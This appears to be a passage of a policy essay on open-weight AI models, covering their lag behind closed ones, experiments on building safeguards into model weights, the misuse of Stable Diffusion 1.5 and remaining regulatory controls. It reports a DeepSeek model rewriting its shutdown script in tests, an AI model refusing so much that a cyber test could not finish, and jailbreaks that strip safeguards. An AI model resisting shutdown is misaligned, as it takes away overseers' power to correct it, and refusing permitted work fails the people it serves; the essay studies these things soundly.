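AISI cares about the lag mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare. A new cyber ability usually appears first in a closed model. Defenders with access to that model can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before an open-weight model with the same ability comes out.

Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that the members used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 ended the head start less than five months later, though Z.ai's two-week delay had extended it slightly. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques.

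Five months can be too little time to protect a system. Suppose defenders take one month to find a flaw in a piece of hospital software, the software's maker takes two months to fix it and the hospital takes three months to install the update. The hospital is then exposed for a month, even though everyone began work on the first day. These numbers are also invented, but the delays are real. A published fix can also help attackers until people install it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

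The head start also depends on keeping attackers away from the closed models, which providers have not always done. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a relatively unskilled hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten violations of their usage rules. Uren concludes that governments should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their networks, because everyone will eventually be able to run a model like Mythos 5 on their own computer.

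I think this goes too far for the strongest models.

Anthropic protected Mythos Preview by restricting who could use it, rather than by relying on refusals. A hacker cannot get round that restriction by rewording a request. But Uren is right that such a restriction only gives defenders more time, which is useful only if they use it to fix things.

Many defenders get no head start. A small clinic outside Project Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview in April, so GLM-5.3 may be the first comparably capable model its security contractor can run. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers.

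### Whether the lag will last

Dborin (*Prediction*, June 2026) extended a trend line on one popular index and projected that open-weight models would catch up with closed ones on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take the date very seriously, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on a different index.

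Mozilla's figures lead to a similar forecast. The length of task that open-weight models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, against every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. One reason to doubt this is that the lag has moved up and down for over two years without disappearing. Raschka finds that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.

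Distillation helps explain why the lag stays short. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, Moonshot worked fast, since Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total when K3 appeared. A developer that trains on a closed model's outputs can follow closely, but it has to wait for that model to go on sale, so distillation alone will not put the developer ahead.

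It also cannot copy answers that the provider blocks. The Decoder suggests that K3 did so well on general tests but so badly on ExploitBench because Anthropic's filters kept advanced attack work out of the training data. If this is right, filters slow the spread of dangerous abilities as well as stopping individual users. But GLM-5.3's much higher score a few weeks later suggests that developers can find other ways to build these abilities.

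Chips are the other constraint on Chinese developers. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export controls cover. If that is true, stricter enforcement could lengthen the lag. So far, though, followers have needed far less computing power than leaders. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and that training GPT-5, which came out over five months earlier, took very roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵. K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, with less than a tenth of the estimated computing.

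The lag also depends on developers continuing to publish their weights. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max. If Moonshot and Z.ai also withheld the weights of their new models, the lag would grow by a day every day, however good those models were.

All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that somebody outside the company can use. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. When a company lends its strongest model to selected defenders but not to the public, the lag that matters to customers is shorter than the one that matters to defence. An ordinary customer compares the open-weight model with the weaker closed model on sale, so the limit on what the provider can demand stays low. The selected defenders have longer to prepare before open-weight models catch up, but they also have the least leverage over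 the provider, because no open-weight model is close to matching the one they would lose by leaving.

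## Experiments with safeguards built into the weights

The more closely open-weight models follow closed ones in capability, the more safety depends on any safeguards their developers build into the weights. Several research teams have measured how long such safeguards last.

### What a download leaves behind

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What happens when someone self-hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider's servers | The user has none, unless they install one |
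| Monitoring and account bans | The provider's servers | They stop |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Every copy has them until someone trains them away |
| Missing knowledge | The weights | It stays missing until someone teaches the model or supplies the facts |

A developer can publish a filter with its model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can easily switch the filter off. This matters less to users who want the protection. For example, a school could run an open-weight model behind Shieldstral, a small classifier from Mistral that, according to The Next Web, screens text and images against rules written in plain language. The classifier would protect the pupils, but it would not stop a stranger from downloading the same model and using it to write malware.

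People can remove trained refusals with little work. Casper and colleagues report that people have made thousands of open-weight text models with disabled safeguards, and they think enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard. A developer can only hope to make removal laborious, so the most important result of each experiment is how much work the attacker had to do.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

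The best results so far come from never training the model on dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, aiming to produce models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. To avoid handling dangerous information, they used a harmless stand-in, a published set of test questions about subjects such as virology and laboratory technique.

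The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then pick out the harmless documents among the rest. The strictest version skipped the classifier and threw out everything the search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

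The researchers then attacked the finished models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the subjects that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights) and about 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training had withstood.

The attack still took little training. The 305 million tokens come to about 0.06% of what the models originally learned from, and training took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can do this much could easily train for longer. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good text. The documents they used, along with the test questions, cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous text would probably be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how much of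 it an attacker would need. If they are right, filtering is a much better defence against a lone amateur than against a government laboratory, which has its own biologists and needs the model less.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested a newer method, which trains a model on filtered data while repeatedly adjusting it to get worse at predicting the unwanted text. The unwanted text in this experiment was medical papers. In a model with a billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone to reach an unfiltered model's level. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, although this trade-off improved as models got larger.

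Teaching the models falsehoods worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the biology documents to include errors, then mixed the results into the training data. This did no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even wrong documents about biology helped the models guess the answers.

### When someone supplies the missing facts

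A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. An AI agent with a search tool routinely looks up information in this way, so filtering protects less when the information is easy to find online.

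O'Brien and colleagues reply that in such cases the model adds little, since a person with a search engine could read the same page. That is true of their questions, which they designed to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract. A model may add more for an amateur who has twenty difficult papers and doesn't know how they fit together, but the experiment did not test whether a filtered model could explain them.

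Another technique, circuit breaking, partly covers this weakness by training a finished model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering the questions even when given the abstract, and models with both protections resisted the attacks better overall than models with only one. But no model withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the facts.

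A filter can also remove too little to make much difference. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an older filter for hazardous content and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the result with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on about twice as much biology data. Without refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology tests. This is unsurprising because a fact that appears in ten papers will usually still appear in some of them after half are removed. Comparing two different models gives only rough evidence, but it suggests that removing some of the material on a subject does not have the same effect as removing all of it.

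It is hard to tell which kind of filtering other developers use. O'Brien and colleagues found that several mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering denies knowledge to everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer wanting to sell a complete model to vetted laboratories and publish a safer one would have to train two models, which is very expensive at the frontier. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to produce both models from a single training run. AE Studio, an American AI company, did the work with Anthropic.

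A method called GRAM adds a small module of extra neurons to the model for each sensitive subject, such as virology. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word, but the training mainly changes the module, so the virology knowledge collects there. After training, the developer can delete the module, which removes most of that knowledge.

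The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million weights. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a subject's module removed the model's knowledge of that subject nearly as well as never training on it. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the deleted subjects, the GRAM model resisted relearning them about as well as a model trained on filtered data, but a model that was trained on everything and then put through an unlearning procedure recovered almost all of its knowledge.

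One training run yields 16 different models if the developer can keep or delete each of four modules. AE Studio proposes deleting the dangerous modules before releasing the weights. If the developer only switched them off, anyone who downloaded the weights could switch them back on.

A developer that wants to publish only one model gains less from GRAM, since ordinary filtering would do. But GRAM may cope better with labelling mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that labelling harmful text is expensive at scale, and that larger models may learn something dangerous from even a few documents that the filter misses. Roland and colleagues tested this kind of failure by removing the labels from half of their data. Filtering treated the unlabelled virology as ordinary text, so the model learned it. GRAM kept all the modules active for unlabelled text, and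 the virology module absorbed much of what the filter would have missed.

The researchers also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Deleting the virology module left the larger models further behind ordinary models of the same size in virology. That is encouraging, but the larger models were still better at virology in absolute terms after the deletion, and the absolute level is what would matter to someone trying to make a virus.

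Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so, according to its paper *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. The experiments measured how well models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task, and the researchers still have to work out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. GLM-5.2 has about 150 times as many weights as the largest model they tested.

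### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that cannot prevent tampering can at least test beforehand what tampering would achieve. OpenAI ran a demanding test of this kind on the larger gpt-oss model before releasing it in August 2025.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They gave gpt-oss extra training using OpenAI's own best methods. One result shows that testing the model as released is not enough. The released model scored zero on a set of questions about planning biological attacks because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it scored above the human experts.

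The fine-tuned gpt-oss did less well on other tests. It still fell far short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that. OpenAI also compared it with o3, a closed model the company had already judged to be below its threshold for "High" capability. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing.

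OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training, so it probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. But a test like this can only set a lower bound on what attackers might achieve, because OpenAI's staff had limited time with the model, while attackers can keep trying new methods on it for years.

Worst-case testing protects people only if a bad result stops the release. gpt-oss passed partly because it was not very dangerous to begin with. OpenAI was treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology at the time, so an equally capable open-weight model might well have failed. DeepSeek also plans to test its models without its own service's filters before publishing their weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

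### One DeepSeek model with and without filters

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives an unusually direct measure of what users lose when they leave the provider's service, because it tested the same model with and without guardrails (additional filters around the model). DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and agreed the fee in advance, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings.

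When tested on whether it would allow itself to be shut down, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them, a reduction of about 70%. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported that a Chinese AI-safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software intended to shut it down.

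Concordia AI noticed that the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test, so it may behave better or worse in real work. The test measured the model's tendency to resist shutdown, but Concordia AI found that the model had limited ability to copy itself or act covertly for long periods.

The guardrails also helped against deliberate misuse. When Concordia AI attacked the model with jailbreaks that it adapted along the way, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia AI tested the model through an API and did not alter the weights, so its figures cover the loss of the filters but not the further damage fine-tuning could do.

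Guardrails can survive self-hosting when the person running the model wants them. A hospital does not want its scheduling system to rewrite its own shutdown script, so it has good reason to install a filter or keep the script where the model can't reach it. For such users, losing the provider's filters is mainly a problem of knowing that the downloaded model needs these protections and covering their cost. Filters won't restrain someone who wants help with a cyberattack, because that person will leave them off.

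### A model with few refusals to lose

Even unmodified, GLM-5.2 had little built-in protection on some dangerous tasks. It refused none of SaferAI's cyber and biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

CAISI, which tests AI models for the American government, got more mixed results than SaferAI. It found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 also refused most cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose.

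Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, but Anthropic's researchers still got past its safeguards in most attempts. Two weeks of work at the end of development can add refusals, but that is too late to change what the model learned during its main training. A developer that wants to filter the training data has to decide to do so months before it knows how capable the model will be.

Closed models have weak refusals too. When the safety research group FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, and Grok 4.5, from xAI, it discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web. Each universal jailbreak works on many kinds of forbidden request. Unlike Z.ai, xAI and Google can block a jailbreak for every user once they know about it.

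### Safeguards lost by accident

O'Brien and colleagues tested how easily harmless fine-tuning damages safeguards by training their models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects came back. The filtered models were unaffected because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

The organisations with the most to gain from open weights may weaken a model's refusals without noticing. A hospital could do this by fine-tuning a model on its own discharge letters to match its house style. The model would still write good letters, so nothing would prompt anyone to check. To detect this, the hospital would have to repeat its safety tests after each round of training, and few hospitals have such tests.

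Flaws in the original model also spread to the models that people build on it. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many developers, sometimes in several countries, and that any of them could introduce harmful behaviour. This makes it hard to say who is responsible.

Repairs spread much less reliably. OpenAI could withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, but it could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than three million times a month. Suppose Alibaba found a serious flaw in the Qwen model beneath SEA-LION and published a corrected version. AI Singapore would have to repeat its own training on the new weights, and a clinic in Jakarta that uses SEA-LION would then have to replace its copy. Either could decide to keep the old model because it works well enough.

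### What researchers gain from open weights

Many of these experiments required access to the weights. Someone who can only send questions to a model cannot test whether it still lacks certain knowledge after 10,000 more steps of training. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning, and researchers have used it to show that safeguards fail, but the provider decides which experiments they may run. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek's R1 as a release that let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

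Shared weights also let researchers build on each other's work. O'Brien and colleagues published both their filtered and unfiltered models, so other teams can study what the filtering changed without paying to train a 6.9-billion-weight model several times.

These benefits do not always require releasing the most capable model. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately trained their models only as far as the experiment required, and the models were weaker than others of the same size. A developer could also lend the weights of a dangerous model to selected laboratories before deciding whether to publish them. But the developer would then choose who examines its model, and it might deny the next one to a university that had annoyed it. Publishing the weights avoids this problem, so the research case for open release is strongest for models that are near the frontier but whose worst-case abilities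 are tolerable.

Outsiders cannot learn from the weights alone why halving the biology data had so little effect in gpt-oss. They would also need to know which documents OpenAI removed. Casper and colleagues argue that the field needs openness about methods and tests as well as weights.

### Which risks a developer can build protection against

Biology is the most promising case. Dangerous knowledge about pathogens consists largely of precise facts from a small share of documents, so a developer can find those documents and leave them out of the training data. The same approach may work for specialised biological models, which developers usually release with open weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested it on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the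 models worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins. The effect tended to grow with model size, up to 3 billion weights.

Tse and colleagues rank data filtering among the most durable defences available for open-weight models, but advise developers not to rely on it alone. That seems right. Filtering can already make weapons-related biology considerably harder to get from a downloaded model, at little extra cost, but it can't keep that knowledge from a skilled group with good data. Nobody has published a tampering test of a thoroughly filtered model anywhere near the size of GLM-5.2.

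Filtering is much less promising for preventing cyberattacks. A model that can find a flaw in a program to fix it can also find the flaw for an attacker, and it learns much of that skill from ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem. Roland and colleagues separated cybersecurity text into its own module, but a model that is worse at predicting such text may still be able to work out an attack from its general knowledge of code. For now, a developer worried about cyber misuse has few safeguards to build into the weights other than refusals. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concludes that companies should not openly release models with these abilities, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

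Filtering also seems to do little about bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. In experiments by other researchers, models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on larger amounts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs some exposure to insults to avoid them, and that it can be rude without knowing any particular fact. Resistance to shutdown may be similar, since it is not obvious that removing any particular set of documents would prevent it.

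Removing knowledge from a model, where it works, also makes the model less useful to people who need that knowledge for legitimate work. If Z.ai had been able to remove GLM-5.2's knowledge of cyberattacks, Hugging Face would probably have had a much worse tool for reading the attacker's log. A vaccine laboratory that downloads a model without virology knowledge has to go back to a closed provider for the complete version, on whatever terms that provider sets. Stronger protection in the weights therefore leaves such users with less leverage with closed providers.

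## Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the controls left after release

If a model's weights contain no lasting safeguards, other people have to limit the harm after release. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model that generates images from written descriptions, is a good test of how well they can do that. People have used it for years to make sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent.

### Abuse images in the training data

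The American company Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. Stability AI paid for the computing power to train it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The model has only about a billion weights, so it runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on data from LAION-5B, an index of billions of web images and captions compiled by the non-profit LAION. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which describes a search of the index for child sexual abuse images. Thiel used PhotoDNA, which gives each picture a digital fingerprint and can recognise a known image even after small edits. Thiel also looked for exact copies of known images and for pictures that closely resembled them,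 and ran classifiers over the data. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reports that the search found more than 3,000 suspected abuse images, about a third of which outside organisations confirmed.

LAION took the index down at once. Eight months later it published a new version with more than 2,000 of the suspected links removed, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The removal did not change models that developers had already trained, and Thiel called for the withdrawal of those "tainted models" as the next step.

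Removing the abuse images before training might not have been enough either. They made up less than a millionth of the index, and a model that can draw children and naked adults may be able to combine the two. To prevent this, a developer would have to filter out most sexual images. Stability AI told IEEE Spectrum that it had filtered the data for later versions. But anyone who disliked those versions could keep using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which in August 2024 was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with over 6 million downloads in a month.

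### How people have used open image models

The Stanford researchers had already warned in June 2023, in a study with the child-safety non-profit Thorn, that offenders were making abuse images with open image generators. Some had fine-tuned models on real abuse images to make new pictures of a particular victim. That October the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that collects reports of such material, studied one dark-web forum where users had posted more than 11,000 AI-generated images in a month. It judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. In December the analytics firm Graphika found dozens of services that "undress" people in ordinary photographs. Many of these services were built on open image generators, probably including Stable Diffusion, according to IEEE Spectrum.

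These counts rarely identify the model behind an image, so nobody can say how much of the harm came from version 1.5. By 2026 offenders could also choose from many newer models. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the non-profit AI Forensics, tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing "Spaces" on Hugging Face, which are apps that people can use on the site without downloading anything. Given an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain request to make the person topless, seven of the nine models complied.

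AI Forensics also created its own Spaces. It reports that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual and that 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. It found that 6.7% targeted a minor. The requests came from visitors to a few image-editing apps, who are probably not typical users of open image models.

Closed providers generally do better. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, although users got around the refusals of xAI's Grok by asking for a transparent bikini.

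### What Runway's withdrawal changed

Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page on 29 August 2024, 22 months after releasing it. The company told reporters this was a "planned deprecation" of old research models. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still available. French police had just arrested the founder of the messaging app Telegram in a case involving child abuse images, and Harris told ABC News that the arrest showed founders could be held personally responsible. Fear of liability may have prompted Runway to act, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

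The model stayed on Civitai, another site for sharing image models, along with hundreds of versions adapted from it. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. A copy reappeared on Hugging Face under a different account. Some users had to change the address from which their software downloaded the weights, but people who had saved a copy had to do nothing.

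### Who can still act

Deleting the original download is one of the weakest ways to intervene. Several other groups can still make misuse harder, so this case does not show that release removes every control point.

| Control point | Who holds it | What it can stop | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing sites | Hugging Face, Civitai | Easy downloads of a model and its adapted versions | Anyone who has a copy or knows another site |
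| Third-party hosts | Companies that run models for others | Harmful requests on their own servers | Self-hosters, and customers of less careful hosts |
| App stores and search engines | Apple, Google | Casual discovery of harmful apps | People who already know a site's address |
| Payment firms | Card networks and payment processors | Businesses that charge for abuse | Free tools, and sites that take cryptocurrency |
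| Chip supply | Chip makers and the governments that license exports | Training large models, or running them for many people | Users of small models, and people who already own chips |
| Liability and fines | Courts and regulators | Companies with a known address and money to lose | Anonymous or offshore operators |
| Criminal law | Police and prosecutors | Any offender they can identify, including a self-hoster | Offenders whom nobody reports or can trace |

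Each of these controls leaves gaps, but someone who avoids one may still be subject to another. A nudification site based offshore may be out of reach of European police but still need a way to accept credit cards.

### Payment firms and model-sharing sites

In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban it had previously resisted on models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

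Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that Hugging Face had not banned the most prolific uploaders. Hugging Face replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and it encouraged people to report such content.

The payment firms had power over Civitai, but the models moved to Hugging Face, where people could download them for free. Hugging Face could have removed them too. Its rules prohibit non-consensual intimate images, yet AI Forensics found evidence that only 3% of the Spaces it audited checked their output. In August 2026 the non-profit built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to produce such images, so the site's size is not a good reason for failing to enforce those rules.

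Spaces should be easier to control than downloads because they run on Hugging Face's servers. So some safeguards are missing because Hugging Face could have added them but has not.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

An EU ban on "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The ban covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider may not offer a system in the EU if its purpose is to make either kind of material.

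The ban can also cover general-purpose image apps. A provider breaks the law if its system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. The regulation suggests measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

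The ban applies more to applications than to weights. Under the AI Act, a model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other components, such as an interface. A website that runs Stable Diffusion 1.5 behind an "upload a photo" button is clearly a system, while a file of weights on a download page probably isn't. According to Stan, AI Forensics argues that the ban will miss the tools on Hugging Face because they don't need to be apps. That seems right for downloads but less so for Spaces, which have interfaces. In AI Forensics' test, most Spaces needed no modification to undress someone in a photo.

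An open-source licence does not exempt a system from the ban. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts many free and open-source systems from the Act, but not those that fall under its prohibitions. Under the regulation, however, what a provider can reasonably do about later misuse depends on how it released the system. A developer who publishes a complete open-source image app can add safeguards before release, but cannot be expected to repair every copy.

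Targeting the application rather than the model makes sense when an image model has many lawful uses. An illustrator and a nudification site may use identical weights, but only the site advertises that it undresses people. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) still calls for the ban to also cover the misuse of open-weight models. Its audit found 50 members of the European Parliament, 46 of them women, depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it online.

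The EU's ban on AI nudification had changed very little on its first day. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online. According to *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026), the ten leading sites had received over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. Only one, a site under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The Austrian Green party complained that Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026).

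It is too early to judge the ban on this, but closing the sites could protect many victims even though the weights would remain available. Free image models have been available for years, yet millions of people still go to a website to make fake nude images of someone, and most of them probably don't want to set up a model themselves.

The European Commission has started with companies it can easily reach, asking Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). But Shultz and colleagues point out that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms. They propose also placing duties on payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars.

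### People who run the model at home

The AI Act does not regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes. If a man runs Stable Diffusion 1.5 at home to make a nude picture of a colleague, she has to rely on other laws, including criminal law, for protection.

Britain has gone further and created offences for supplying tools that create or share fake intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on these offences. Such laws can deter someone who runs a nudification service in Britain, but they help much less when police cannot find the supplier. Someone who runs a model themselves and keeps the images private may never be noticed.

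Developers can also prohibit harmful uses in a model's licence, but this is a weak control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited this. A developer also has to discover a breach before it can sue.

### Where export controls still reach

Export controls can stop a company from serving foreigners when the company runs the model itself, as they did with Anthropic in June. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints", because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

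The most obvious point of control is the decision to publish. A government could require developers to get a licence before releasing the weights of a dangerous model. US export rules generally exempt software and technology that is already public, so an American restriction would have to come before the release. The US Commerce Department can give orders to OpenAI, but it has no authority over Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi K3. The Chinese government does have that authority, and its proposed ban on exporting offensive cyber AI could restrict such releases.

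Chips are another chokepoint, and a much more effective one for large models than for small ones. Kimi K3 needs two servers with eight advanced chips each, and training its successor will take far more chips. A government that restricts chip sales can slow the successor down and limit how many people can run K3. Such controls can't stop people from running Stable Diffusion 1.5, because it runs on gaming computers and no government is going to ban those. As chips improve, larger models will also become too easy to run for these controls to work.

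### EU duties for the most capable models

The EU also regulates models themselves, and it is stricter with those that pose "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its other duties, but CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that models with systemic risk do not qualify. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules in August 2026.

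Developers of open-weight models have to do most of the useful safety work before release. As Özcan and colleagues note, the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that developers can't easily monitor released models. It encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will build on the model.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but the Commission can also designate models below this threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is far above the threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, although the two scored almost the same on general ability. Larger models such as Kimi K3 may well be above it. But a developer that follows the leaders using less compute could publish a model about as capable as a regulated closed one without triggering the presumption. The Commission would then have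 to notice the model and designate it.

The rules for people who modify models leave a wider gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model may take on a provider's duties, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing safeguards takes far less computing power. When O'Brien and colleagues taught their filtered models the missing biology, they used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. The one-third test will almost never apply to someone who removes a model's refusals, though it is useful for deciding when a company has built what amounts to a new model.

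### 175,000 exposed servers

Many people run open-weight models where no provider monitors them. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, looked for computers running Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting language models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. Over 293 days of scanning, the study found 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries.

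The researchers saw 36% of these servers just once, while about 23,000 were online often enough to account for most of the observations. The servers mostly ran small, compressed models from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families, which fit on ordinary hardware. Nearly half advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems.

The scan could not detect self-hosted models that their owners kept private, so the total number of unmonitored machines must be larger. These machines are not necessarily used maliciously. The researchers found instructions designed to remove safety limits on at least 201 servers, or about one in 870, but they could read only the instructions that a server revealed.

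Criminals can also use an exposed server without its owner knowing. A stranger could use a model on someone's home computer to write thousands of scam emails, and the owner would pay for the electricity. Police who traced the emails to that computer would find the owner instead of the scammer.

Some control points remain even here. About a third of the servers were in the largest commercial clouds, where the provider can shut them down. Another third were on home and telecom networks, where SentinelLABS thinks there is often no one who can do this. The researchers could not classify the network behind 16 to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. No single company or government could switch off all the servers, but a handful of developers made most of the models and can still decide what to release next.

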